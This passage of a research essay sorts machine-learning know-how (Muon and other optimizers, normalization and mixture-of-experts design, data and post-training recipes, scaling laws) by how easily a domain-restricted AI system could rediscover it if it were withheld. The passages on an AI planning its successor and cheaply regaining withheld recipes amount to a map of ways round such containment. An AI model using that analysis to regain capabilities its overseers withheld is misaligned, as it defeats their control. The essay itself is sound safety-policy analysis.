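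In 2020, a builder sorting know-how would have put learning rates for wide networks among the things people learn by trial. By 2022, a few lines of algebra and the law of large numbers were enough to derive the rule. Items tend to move from trial to derivation as theory advances, so any list of withheld items will need regular review. *Tensor Programs V* was the fifth paper in a series, though, and a system that knows probability theory might never think to look for such a rule. But a system good enough to do original research in physics could probably find it after noticing that its wide networks were unstable in training.

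### Muon

AdamW treats a weight matrix as a list of separate numbers. Muon, which Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, introduced for the hidden layers of networks, treats it as a matrix. Every matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and those amounts are its singular values. A typical gradient has a few large singular values and many small ones, so an ordinary update mostly changes the weights in a few directions. Muon makes all the singular values roughly equal before it updates the weights:

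1. Average recent gradients into a matrix M, as in momentum.
2. Divide M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that every singular value lies between 0 and 1. Call the result X.
3. Replace X with aX + bXXᵀX + c(XXᵀ)²X, and do this five times.
4. Subtract the result, times the learning rate, from the weights.

The third step is a Newton–Schulz iteration, a method that numerical analysts have studied for decades, according to *Gram Newton-Schulz*, a technical article on speeding it up. Each round keeps the directions and changes each singular value s to as + bs³ + cs⁵. The classical version uses 1.5s − 0.5s³, which converges to exactly 1, but slowly. A singular value of 0.01 reaches only 0.08 after five rounds. With Muon's usual coefficients, a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315, the same value goes to 0.03, 0.12, 0.40, 1.09 and then 0.70. A singular value of 0.9 ends at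 0.68 after five rounds. The results never settle at 1, but the two directions now count about equally, even though one started 90 times weaker.

Once someone has decided that the singular values need only be roughly equal, knowledge of numerical analysis is enough to find coefficients like these. Experiments established that rough equality is enough. They also contradict the simplest explanation of why Muon works. *What really matters in matrix-whitening optimizers?* reports that accuracy in equalizing the singular values does not by itself explain the performance of this family of optimizers.

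Muon needed further changes before it worked in large models. According to *MuonAll* (2025), an earlier study introduced two of them, adding weight decay and adjusting the size of the updates for each parameter. The Chinese company Moonshot AI then used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes training on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

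The variant, MuonClip, limits attention scores, which measure how relevant each token is to each other token and can grow out of control during training. After each step, if the largest score exceeds a threshold, MuonClip shrinks the two sets of weights that produce it. Kimi's own page gives the rule. If the threshold were 100 and the largest score 400, MuonClip could halve both sets to bring the score down to 100. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026) explains that DeepSeek's V4 model also uses Muon but leaves this step out, because another part of its design already limits the scores. V4 also refines Muon by running eight rounds with the usual coefficients, then two with coefficients of 2, −1.5 and 0.5. Those last two rounds take a singular value of 0.70 to 0.97 and then to 1.00.

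SOAP, a related optimizer, shows why small experiments may not be enough. To save time, its standard version updates some internal statistics only about every ten steps. Khona and colleagues found that, with large batches, this made a 621-million-parameter model oscillate early in training before it recovered. At 8 billion parameters, the same setting ruined the run. Updating the statistics at every step fixed the problem, but only if the update included the current gradient. An engineer who saw only the smaller run could easily have ignored the early oscillation.

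### What the better optimizers are worth

Inventors of new optimizers have often claimed that their methods train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues tested ten of them against AdamW, tuning each one separately. The best were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 130 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, the gains no longer showed up on benchmarks. After training on eight times the usual amount of data, the model trained with AdamW averaged 67.15 and the one trained with Muon averaged 66.98.

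Many of the earlier claims came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Several papers took their baseline from the published recipe for GPT-3, and Wen and colleagues made training with that recipe up to twice as fast by changing the learning rate alone. Using the same settings for every optimizer doesn't make a comparison fair either, because the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for Lion, an optimizer found by automated search.

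Wen and colleagues predicted from the trend that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Khona and colleagues have since tested much larger models and found that Muon still has an advantage, especially with large batches. On a 72-billion-parameter model, Muon with twice the batch size reached a lower loss than AdamW. It averaged higher on coding benchmarks (63.5 against 59.0) but lower on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0). They did not tune each optimizer separately, so their results don't provide a speed-up figure to compare with the 1.1.

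Batch size probably explains much of the disagreement. Khona and colleagues used batches of 25 million tokens or more, far larger than the smallest in the earlier study. Wen and colleagues say batch size explains most of their disagreement with a 2025 benchmark that ranked Muon lower and used much smaller batches than theirs. If so, Muon is most useful to a developer with enough chips to process huge batches.

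Which optimizer is faster also depends on whether one measures data or training time. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, compared Muon and AdamW on very small models using a single chip. Muon won all 20 comparisons when both optimizers saw the same data. For equal training time, AdamW did 3% to 7% better on language, because Muon's matrix calculations took up more than half of the time. That overhead is much smaller in large, well-engineered runs, where *Gram Newton-Schulz* puts it at 2% to 17% of training time.

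Akhtar and colleagues also measured how much tuning matters. They had 23 candidate configurations for each optimizer. Picking one at random gave a result 13.7% worse than the best for Muon and 7.5% worse for AdamW. Trying ten and keeping the best reduced the gap to 0.7% for Muon and 0.1% for AdamW.

### How this group answers the four questions

| Item | Follows from shared mathematics? | Needed in an allowed field? | Cost of doing without it | Cost of finding it again |
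|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability limit and momentum | Yes | Yes | Slow or failed runs | Almost none |
| Adam and AdamW | The parts do, but their success is empirical | Yes, wherever scientists train networks | Probably large | Low |
| Square-root batch rule | Yes, after choosing what to hold constant | Sometimes | A new search for each batch size | Low |
| μP | Yes, with effort | Rarely | A new search for each width | Some theory, or small runs at several widths |
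| Values of the settings | Mostly no | For small networks | Up to 2× for a poor learning rate | Small runs, a few percent of a large one at most |
| Muon | The iteration does, but its benefit is empirical | Sometimes | 1.1× to 1.4× after fair tuning | Low for the basic method |
| Fixes for faults in large runs | Partly | No | Possibly a failed run | High if the fault appears only at scale |

Most optimizers and hyperparameter settings are poor candidates for withholding because they fail the first two questions. Even Muon is already in scientific use. NequIP, a package for modelling the forces between atoms, includes it, so a chemistry system that knew the package well would know the optimizer.

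Lacking this knowledge would also cause only a modest delay. At the sixfold yearly rate of progress from the previous section, a factor of 1.4 equals about ten weeks of progress and a factor of 1.1 about three. A bad learning rate can hurt training more than the lack of Muon, but it is also the easiest item on the list to correct. Finding Muon didn't require a large cluster, since Jordan and colleagues tested it on a language model with only 124 million parameters.

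The best candidates to withhold are the fixes for faults in large runs, including the remedy for SOAP and perhaps the control on attention scores. No allowed field needs these fixes, and small experiments may not reveal the faults. The same goes for tested settings for models with many billions of parameters, although a system that can run a few dozen smaller models could estimate most of those settings. Withholding the fixes or the settings would only delay a system with a large cluster.

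## Sorting architecture changes and data recipes

Besides the optimizer, the result of training depends on the network's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers, and on the training text. A few lines of algebra explain many architecture choices, because each choice prevents a failure that is easy to describe, but algebra is much less help in choosing the text.

### Architecture choices and the failures they prevent

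*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives the full recipe for six language models, one of which has 64 layers. Without residual connections, each layer in a stack that deep replaces its input x with f(x), and the chain rule multiplies the slopes of all the layers to get the gradient at the bottom. The product is about 0.001 if every slope is 0.9, which means the early layers barely learn, and about 450 if every slope is 1.1. A residual connection adds the layer's input back to its output, giving x + f(x), which has the slope 1 + f′(x). A layer that contributes little therefore has a slope near 1, and the gradient passes through it almost unchanged.

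By the early 1990s, researchers had worked out why gradients vanish over long chains of computation, which gave them reason to expect that very deep networks would be hard to train. But residual connections became standard only after a 2015 experiment in which a plain 56-layer image network fitted even its training data worse than a 20-layer one. Vanishing gradients are probably not the whole explanation, because those networks already used normalization to keep their gradients at a reasonable size. A physicist could also arrive at residual connections from Euler's method for solving differential equations, since x + f(x) is one step of it.

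Repeated addition lets the numbers inside a network build up, so engineers also rescale them. The usual method, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. Engineers can apply it to each block's input or output. *Cracks in the Foundation* (Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, 2026) compared the two placements in models of about 7 billion parameters. Every run that normalized only the outputs and left attention unchanged diverged. Engineers learned this from the failed runs and only afterwards explained it, in the paper's account, by large attention scores destabilizing the gradients more under that placement.

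One refinement of RMSNorm began with algebra. The largest entry RMSNorm can produce is the square root of the number of entries in the vector, reached when a single entry dominates. The 64-layer model's vectors have 5,120 entries, so the limit is about 72. Splitting each vector into four groups and normalizing them separately halves the limit to about 36. The K2 team reports that this made training much more stable. Its widest model used ordinary RMSNorm and had loss spikes, after which the team returned to earlier checkpoints, though the spikes may have had other causes.

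### Attention that gets stuck

An attention layer computes a query vector and a key vector for each token. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query and the other's key, divided by a constant. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.

Query-key normalization, or QK norm, rescales every query and key to a standard length, which prevents attention weights from getting too extreme to train. Suppose a token's scores for two other tokens are 1 and 0. Softmax gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and training can still shift them. If the query and keys all grow four times longer, the scores become 16 and 0, and the smaller weight falls to about one in nine million. The gradient through the softmax is proportional to the product of the two weights, so it almost disappears and training can barely change them.

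Softmax is the Boltzmann distribution of statistical mechanics, and Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* that a longer query vector acts like a lower temperature. A system that knows physics could therefore use a record of the attention scores to work out why attention had frozen.

It is harder to predict how much the remedy harms a model's performance. Tao and colleagues shuffled key lengths among tokens in a 190-million-parameter model, and its loss rose by 0.188, so the model had been using those lengths. In a model with QK norm, the loss rose by only 0.00012 because normalization had already discarded the information. QK norm still lowered the 190-million-parameter model's training loss from 3.86 to 3.78. At 7 billion parameters, it made almost no difference (2.25 against 2.24).

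Bertsch and colleagues found a larger drawback that the ordinary loss did not show. They trained 26 models on the same data, varying normalization and three other design choices, then trained each one briefly on long documents. Scores on a long-document benchmark ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Removing QK norm from the Olmo 3 design and moving its normalization to the inputs raised the score by 6 points. The loss at the end of pretraining explained only 29% of the variation in these scores, and the average of 16 standard benchmarks explained 17%.

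The choices also interacted. Sliding windows, which let some layers see only nearby tokens, lowered performance by about 1 point in a model where every query had its own keys. In models that shared keys among queries to save memory, they lowered it by 9 points on average. An engineer who tested the two changes separately could easily have accepted both. The study took more than 170,000 GPU hours, far more than a system with one machine could use.

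### Keeping all the experts busy

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The largest K2-Horizon model has 192 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token, plus one that processes every token. It has about 376 billion parameters but uses only 24 billion for each token.

Routers tend to overuse some experts. An expert that happens to do well early receives more tokens, so it learns faster and then receives even more, while others go unused. A common remedy is to add a penalty to the loss. In the simplest case, where each token goes to one expert, the penalty is proportional to E × (f₁p₁ + … + f_E p_E), where E is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives, and pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. With four experts, the expression equals 1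 if the load is even and 4 if the router sends every token to one expert with probability 1.

Engineers found this failure through experiments, but anyone who has studied positive feedback could have predicted it. Engineers still have to tune the penalty's strength by trial and error, because too strong a penalty sends tokens to experts that don't suit them.

Getting this right is worth a lot. The K2 team trained a sparse model with 4.7 billion active parameters on the same data as its 32-billion-parameter dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Near the end of pretraining, the sparse model was only 1.2 to 3.7 points behind on four benchmarks, with about a seventh of the compute per token. (It also had two changes to its attention layers, so the experts may not deserve all the credit.)

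### A pretraining corpus, step by step

Engineers have documented data recipes about as thoroughly as architectures, at least in open projects. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every step the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) took to build the training data for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

**Extraction.** Ai2 used a program called Resiliparse to separate the text of each web page from its menus, advertisements and code. It was following *DataComp-LM* (2024), an earlier open project that trained models on the output of different extractors. *DataComp-LM* found that Resiliparse and another extractor, trafilatura, both beat the archive's own text files by at least 2.5 points on the project's benchmark average, and that Resiliparse ran eight times as fast as trafilatura. Simple rules then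 removed spam, pages in other languages, and documents that were too short, too long or too repetitive, cutting Ai2's collection from 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion.

**Deduplication.** Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion documents. To find near-copies, Ai2 used MinHash, which treats each document as a set of short word sequences. A hash function gives each sequence a pseudorandom number, and the program keeps the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their overlap, which is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences across the two. If two documents overlap by 75%, about 75 of 100 hash functions will give them the same smallest number. This step left 9.8 billion documents, and removing repeated passages then cut the remaining text by 14%.

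The choice of deduplication method seems to matter little. In *DataComp-LM*, MinHash and a quite different technique led to scores within 0.2 points of each other. It is less clear how widely to apply deduplication. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes removing near-copies within each web crawl separately, whereas Ai2 removed exact copies across all crawls at once. FineWeb's ablations showed a gain from each of its main steps, from deduplication to the final filters.

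**Quality filtering.** Ai2 trained a simple classifier to distinguish text resembling good answers and explanations from ordinary web text. It then sorted the documents into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers. Ai2 got better results by repeating the best text than by the usual approach of keeping everything above a threshold. In one example, it discarded the bottom 40% and used the top 5% seven times.

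Developers set filtering thresholds by trial. *GneissWeb* (2025) lists the thresholds used to build FineWeb, including a minimum score of 0.65 from a program that recognizes English. FineWeb-Edu, a subset of educational pages, keeps 1.3 trillion tokens at a score threshold of 3 and 5.4 trillion at a threshold of 2. The educational subset raised the benchmark average by about 2% over FineWeb's.

**Mixing.** To decide how much to take from each source, Ai2 used a method from Chen, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*. It works in three stages:

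1. Train many tiny models, each on a different random mixture. Ai2's had 30 million parameters and saw 3 billion tokens, and the rule of thumb was five models per source or topic.
2. For each benchmark task, fit a regression that predicts the score from the proportions in the mixture.
3. Find the mixture with the best predicted average, without repeating any source more than about four to seven times.

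Ai2 tested the resulting mixture of web topics on models with a billion parameters. Performance improved on most of the 54 tasks and fell slightly on 13. The final corpus was 76% web pages, 14% scientific and other academic documents, 7% code and about 3% mathematical text. These proportions suit Ai2's goals, and the method produced different mixtures when the team optimized for question answering, mathematics or coding instead.

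The K2 team trusted small runs less. It chose its data mixture by predicting benchmark scores at full scale, which led to a larger share of web text. It also generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, more than Ai2's entire corpus.

In **midtraining**, near the end of training, engineers switch to a smaller and more carefully chosen data mixture. Ai2's midtraining mixture had 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the total, with much more mathematics, code and worked reasoning than the earlier mixture. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics score from 23.5 to 59.8 and its coding score from 19.8 to 31.9.

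Ai2 used short training runs to choose the datasets. It typically trained a partly trained model on 5 billion tokens of a candidate dataset and 5 billion of web text, then compared it with a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. It tested 25 mathematical sources in 80 such runs and kept five. It then used longer runs to test how the datasets worked together. A mixture heavy in mathematics, code and reasoning raised the mathematics score from 57.3 to 60.8 but lowered the score on non-scientific multiple-choice questions from 77.4 to 69.6.

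A final stage taught the models to handle long documents, and the proportions of the data mattered there too. Scores on ordinary tasks fell by 2.5 points when long documents made up about two thirds of the data, but by only 0.8 when they made up one third.

### Post-training recipes

Ai2 post-trained its reasoning models in three steps. It started with supervised training on about 2.3 million prompts with worked answers to imitate. It then used preference training on 200,000 pairs of answers, which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Finally, it used reinforcement learning on about 100,000 prompts, most of which had answers that a program could check.

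In the reinforcement learning step, the model answers each problem several times and receives a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. If it gets two out of eight right, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer scores 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. When training the smaller model, Ai2 therefore removed problems that the model already solved more than 62.5% of the time.

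On a set of competition mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 66.2 after supervised training, 70.7 after preference training and 72.5 after reinforcement learning. Another three weeks of reinforcement learning raised the score to 78.1.

Statisticians would recognize subtracting an average as a way to reduce noise, but other parts of the recipe are harder to anticipate. Ai2's model got worse when it was trained further on answers from a strong model, Qwen 3 32B, but improved when it was trained on the contrast between such answers and bad ones from a tiny model. The K2 team found that reinforcement learning on mathematics made its smallest model's answers lose variety, and solved this by alternating mathematics with coding. Ettinger and colleagues say that the theory of post-training is less developed than the theory of pretraining, so they had to run more experiments.

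### Is data curation the most distinctive part?

Data curation is arguably the part of machine learning most specific to the field, because so little of it can be worked out in advance. Several of Ai2's results support this. To select long documents, the team tried a measure designed to detect connections between distant passages. It did no better than discarding the documents that an ordinary file-compression program shrank the most or the least. Of five kinds of synthetic text in one public dataset, only one was worth using. When the midtraining data included the markers that separate turns in a chat, the model began to produce them, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 49 to 0.

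However, the methods come largely from other fields. Search engineers developed MinHash to find duplicate web pages. Ai2 identified the key terms in long documents with tf-idf, a standard formula in information retrieval that gives more weight to words common in one document but rare in others. *Dripper* (2025), which uses a small language model to extract the main text of web pages, cites research on the same problem from 2013. Dividing documents into 480 groups and sampling them at different rates is what survey statisticians call stratified sampling. The search for the best mixture closely resembles work in chemistry, where researchers test blends of ingredients and fit a regression to the results. Much of the rest is ordinary data cleaning.

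So the claim is true of the findings but not of the methods. Removing everything about deduplication or sampling would damage a system's knowledge of statistics and computing, and would be hard to justify in any case. Removing only the findings, such as which sources help a language model and in what proportions, would take away very little that a physicist or chemist needs.

### What to withhold from this group

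| Item | Follows from shared mathematics? | Needed in an allowed field? | Cost of doing without it | Cost of finding it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual connections | Largely | Yes, in scientific networks | Deep networks train badly | Almost none |
| Normalization, including QK norm | The remedies do, but their side effects are empirical | The basic forms | Failed runs or weak handling of long documents | Low for stability, high for side effects |
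| Load balancing | Yes, except the strength of the penalty | Rarely | Much of a roughly sevenfold saving per token | Low |
| Methods for cleaning and sampling data | Yes | Yes | Modest for any one method | Low |
| Quality thresholds and source proportions | No | No | Probably large | Low, if small runs are reliable |
| Late-training mixture | No | No | Large in mathematics and code | A few percent of a large run |
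| Post-training recipes | Partly | Rarely | Large | Moderate to high |

Most architecture changes are poor candidates for withholding. The sevenfold saving from sparse models would equal about a year of progress at the sixfold yearly rate, but the design is well known and an overloaded expert is easy to spot in a small experiment. The ablations in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* showed that many lesser improvements add little. The exception is knowledge of how design choices interact. For example, Bertsch and colleagues needed a large cluster to uncover the combined effect of these choices on long documents.

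The value of a data recipe is harder to express as a compute-equivalent gain, because a better mixture can improve one skill and harm another. Still, the differences can be large. Apertus 8B, another open model, used nearly three times the compute of Ai2's 7-billion-parameter model but scored 29.3 in mathematics, against 59.8 for Ai2's model after midtraining. Apertus's makers also wanted it to work in many languages, so its data recipe explains only part of the gap. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026) reports that a 2.7-billion-parameter model roughly matched a slightly larger one from another developer on less than half the tokens, though the two models also had different architectures.

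Finding a good pretraining mixture again may take very little compute. For 24 topics, Ai2's rule of thumb is to train 120 tiny models, which takes about 6.5 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, less than 0.01% of the compute for pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model. An AI agent might be able to run such a search. Small runs can also help predict the results of larger ones. Ai2 used its four smaller Olmicro models to predict the average benchmark score of the largest to within 0.3 points. But the K2 team's experience suggests that the best mixture for a small model may not be the best for a large one.

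The late-training mixture takes more compute to rediscover, because the candidates have to be tested on a model that is already fairly capable. If each of Ai2's 80 mathematical trials used 10 billion tokens and a model with 7 billion parameters, the trials took about 3.4 × 10²² operations, or 3% of the large pretraining run, and that covers only mathematics. Only a system with a cluster could run such trials.

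The late-training mixture and the post-training recipes are therefore the best candidates to withhold. The post-training recipes look especially valuable because Jared Kaplan credits much of Claude's recent improvement to reinforcement learning. But they are awkward to withhold from a system built for mathematics, because its builders will probably train it with reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check.

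## Sorting scaling laws

Before a large training run, engineers must decide how many parameters the model should have and how many tokens to train it on. Trying several answers at full size would take too much compute, so they train many small models, fit a curve to the results and extrapolate. The fitted formula, called a scaling law, predicts a model's loss from its size, data and compute.

### Dividing a compute budget

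The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss a perfect model would still have, since no model can predict the next word of a text with certainty. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from the limited number of training tokens. Researchers find E, A, B, a and b by fitting the formula to the results of training runs.

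To process one token, the network does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and computing the gradients takes about four more operations per parameter. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses this total of six to estimate training compute C as about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. On a fixed budget, a model that is 1% larger has to train on about 1% less text.

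To find the best size, replace D with C/(6N) in the formula and set the slope with respect to N to zero. The result is

aA/N^a = bB/D^b

At this point, the loss saved by a slightly larger model exactly equals the loss added by the text it has to give up. Solving for N gives

N = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b)) × (C/6)^(b/(a+b))

and D is whatever the budget then allows. If a and b are equal, N and D both grow with the square root of compute, so a budget four times as large calls for twice the parameters and twice the text.

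*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the constants and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. For a budget of 5.76 × 10²³ operations, which is what DeepMind used to train its language model Gopher, the formula gives about 72 billion parameters and 1.33 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. The limited size adds 0.081 to E and the limited data adds 0.077, for a total loss of about 1.97.

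### Two teams, two recommendations

Kaplan and colleagues had given very different advice two years earlier. (Kaplan and McCandlish were then at OpenAI, and both are now at Anthropic.) They found that loss fell along smooth curves over more than six orders of magnitude, and concluded that most of any extra compute should go into larger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens.

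Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and estimated the best allocation in three ways. By all three estimates, the model and the data should grow at about the same rate. To test this, they spent roughly Gopher's budget on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It answered 67.6% of questions correctly on an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

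They suspected that the earlier team had gone wrong by using one learning rate schedule for runs of every length. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested that explanation with more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced the older method, then corrected one detail at a time and measured how fast the best model size grew with compute, expressed as an exponent. An exponent of 0.5 means model size and data grow equally fast.

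| Method | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 method | 0.84 |
| Last layer included in the compute | 0.71 |
| Shorter warmup for smaller models | 0.60 |
| Learning rate schedule matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Batch size and optimizer settings tuned for each size | 0.50 |

The schedule made little difference, and the runs in the final row didn't use it; they kept the learning rate constant after warmup. The other three details mattered because they distorted the results of small models most. The last layer turns the network's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates the compute by about 10% for the larger models in the study but by about 90% for the smallest. The old warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens regardless of model size, so some small models reached their best stopping point before the warmup was over. With the old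 batch size, small models took only a few hundred training steps. These errors changed the slope of the fitted line, and extrapolating the line to large models magnified the error.

Hoffmann and colleagues also made a mistake in their third method, which fitted the formula directly. It implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's budget, while the other two methods implied about 20. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from the positions and colors of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They also noticed that the reported margins of error were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The original team confirmed that the error arose because its fitting program had stopped too early. The refitted formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods.

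A good statistician who had never trained a network could have caught the second mistake, and so could a domain-restricted system that knows statistics. Catching the first, a warmup that is too long for small models, takes some familiarity with training.

### What a bad allocation costs

With the refitted constants, Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens give a predicted loss of about 2.00. This is only 0.03 above the best achievable with its compute, but a gap of that size takes a lot of compute to close because, when N and D are both optimal, the loss above E shrinks in proportion to C^(−ab/(a+b)), or C^(−0.178). By that rule, a model with 47 billion parameters trained on about 890 billion tokens would also have reached 2.00, using 2.5 × 10²³ operations, half of what the 6ND rule gives for Gopher.

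The same calculation shows how much extra compute a model needs if it is too large for its budget. A model twice as large as it should be needs about 1.2 times the compute to reach the same loss. One four times too large needs 1.9 times, and one ten times too large needs 5.7 times. If a developer starts with a well-proportioned model and scales its compute up a thousandfold using the 2020 advice, the model grows 155-fold instead of 35-fold. This makes it 4.5 times too large and wastes more than half of the compute.

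A twofold waste equals about five months of progress at the sixfold yearly rate used earlier. Correcting it gains more than Muon does and requires no new technique.

### Methods, regularities and constants

Withholding "scaling laws" could mean withholding any of three things, which fare very differently under the four questions.

Researchers fit scaling laws with ordinary statistics. They take logarithms, fit a line or a curve, and check it against runs they held back. Hoffmann and colleagues used a fitting criterion from 1964 that limits the influence of outliers. Physicists need the same methods, so a system that could not use them would be useless for physics.

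The regularity is that loss keeps following such a curve over a huge range of sizes. Statistics suggests the form of the formula, because it is standard to split an error into an unavoidable part, a part due to a limited model and a part due to limited data. Porian and colleagues cite theorists who derived equal growth of model and data in simplified settings. But people learned from experiments, not theory, that the pattern holds for real language models over so many orders of magnitude. The finding also fits in one sentence, so a single overlooked passage in the training data could reveal it.

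It already appears in the literature of fields the system is supposed to cover. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains both sets of results, and *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) discusses Chinchilla and its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Particle physicists also use the method. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) fits the same formula to networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles from collisions. The best allocation was balanced for networks trained from scratch, but weighted strongly toward data for networks first pretrained on a second collection of jets.

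A scaling law's constants are specific to a particular recipe. Kaplan and colleagues noted that some of theirs depend on how text is split into tokens and have no fundamental meaning. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) fitted new constants for a European project that builds open language models. The standard formula predicted their largest model poorly, so they switched to one that raises the sum of the size and data terms to a power, which cut the typical error from 0.0174 to 0.0056. *Skaling* (2026), which introduced that version, compares the two formulas on an earlier collection of runs. Both extrapolated far beyond the data about equally well when fitted to the full grid of runs, but when they were fitted to only an L-shaped part of it, the standard formula's error was six times as large.

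At Gopher's compute budget, the constants in Ajroldi and colleagues' better formula imply a model of about 37 billion parameters, half the size that Besiroglu and colleagues' constants imply. This figure is rough because it extrapolates far from models of at most 1.7 billion parameters. Even if it is right, a developer who borrowed the wrong set of constants would need only about 1.2 times as much compute. A developer therefore gains something from knowing another team's constants, mainly by avoiding errors as large as Gopher's, but gains little more from knowing its own exactly.

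### What a planner gains from predicting returns

An AI system that plans its own successor has to choose between many uses of the same chips. With a scaling law, it can roughly estimate the benefit of each before committing the compute. With the refitted constants, ten times Gopher's compute budget would lower the best achievable loss from 1.97 to 1.92. A new technique that lowers the loss by 0.01 at Gopher's budget is worth about as much as 45% more compute. The system can then compare a month spent looking for such techniques with a month spent on a longer run. Without a scaling law, it could still measure the 0.01 reduction but could not convert it into a compute-equivalent gain.

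It also helps a planner judge which small experiments to trust. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) revisited whether to normalize the input of each block in a network or to normalize after adding the block's output back, a question that took the field almost three years to settle. They trained models of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters with many random settings, using as much compute as a handful of runs with a billion parameters. Normalizing the inputs was easier to tune and gave better results across the sizes they tested, which matches the field's answer.

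Lourie and colleagues point out that experiments, rather than final training runs, account for most of the cost of developing a model. A system that can identify which experiments carry over to larger models can skip many of the others.

### Reasons to rate scaling laws lower

Scaling laws have strategic value, but a system with some compute can recover most of it. Lourie and colleagues found that a scaling law shows up even in models with 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on one chip. Earlier researchers had missed it because small models are very sensitive to their settings. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings tried at each model size, the law was absent or too noisy to estimate. It was clearly visible with 64 combinations and could be estimated accurately with 256. Larger models are less sensitive, so a thorough search is needed only for the smallest ones, which take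 the least compute to train. A system that did not know this might give up too early, though one with a background in experimental science would probably try more settings before concluding that there was no pattern.

Scaling laws fitted to small runs can be extrapolated only so far. In the same study, laws fitted to separate samples of runs agreed near the data but diverged further out, because their estimates of the unavoidable loss E differed widely. In the comparison of normalization methods, the fits predicted that the design that lost at every tested size would eventually win when each design was given its own E, but not when the designs shared one. Ajroldi and colleagues trust their fits over roughly one order of magnitude and leave open whether they hold beyond that. But Chinchilla shows that much longer extrapolations can work. In one of the methods used to design it, the largest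 experiments took nearly 200 times less compute than the final model.

Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data and found that performance on specific tasks closely followed a simple linear trend only 39% of the time. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes tasks on which larger models do worse, and others on which performance falls before it rises. The Claude models mentioned earlier are another example, with nearly equal pretraining loss but rising capability scores.

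The objection is weaker for someone improving a model than for someone forecasting its abilities. Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that models trained on the same data and with the same loss have about the same abilities, whatever their size or architecture. A planner can therefore use loss alone to compare two architectures, but not to compare two data mixtures.

Finally, developers often have good reasons to ignore the optimum. A smaller model costs less to run, so they train it well past that point. The overview for statisticians mentions an 8-billion-parameter model that was still improving after up to 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per parameter. The classical laws also assume that the model is never trained on the same text twice. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) proposes an extended law for developers who run short of fresh text, in which each reused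 token counts as some fraction of a new one.

### Reinforcement learning follows a different curve

All the laws so far describe pretraining rather than reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, called the scaling of such training "more art than science" and ran the first large systematic study of it, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. (One GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour.) They measured the pass rate, the share of a model's answers to held-out mathematics problems that were correct. Since a pass rate has a ceiling, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

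R = R₀ + (Rmax − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^s)

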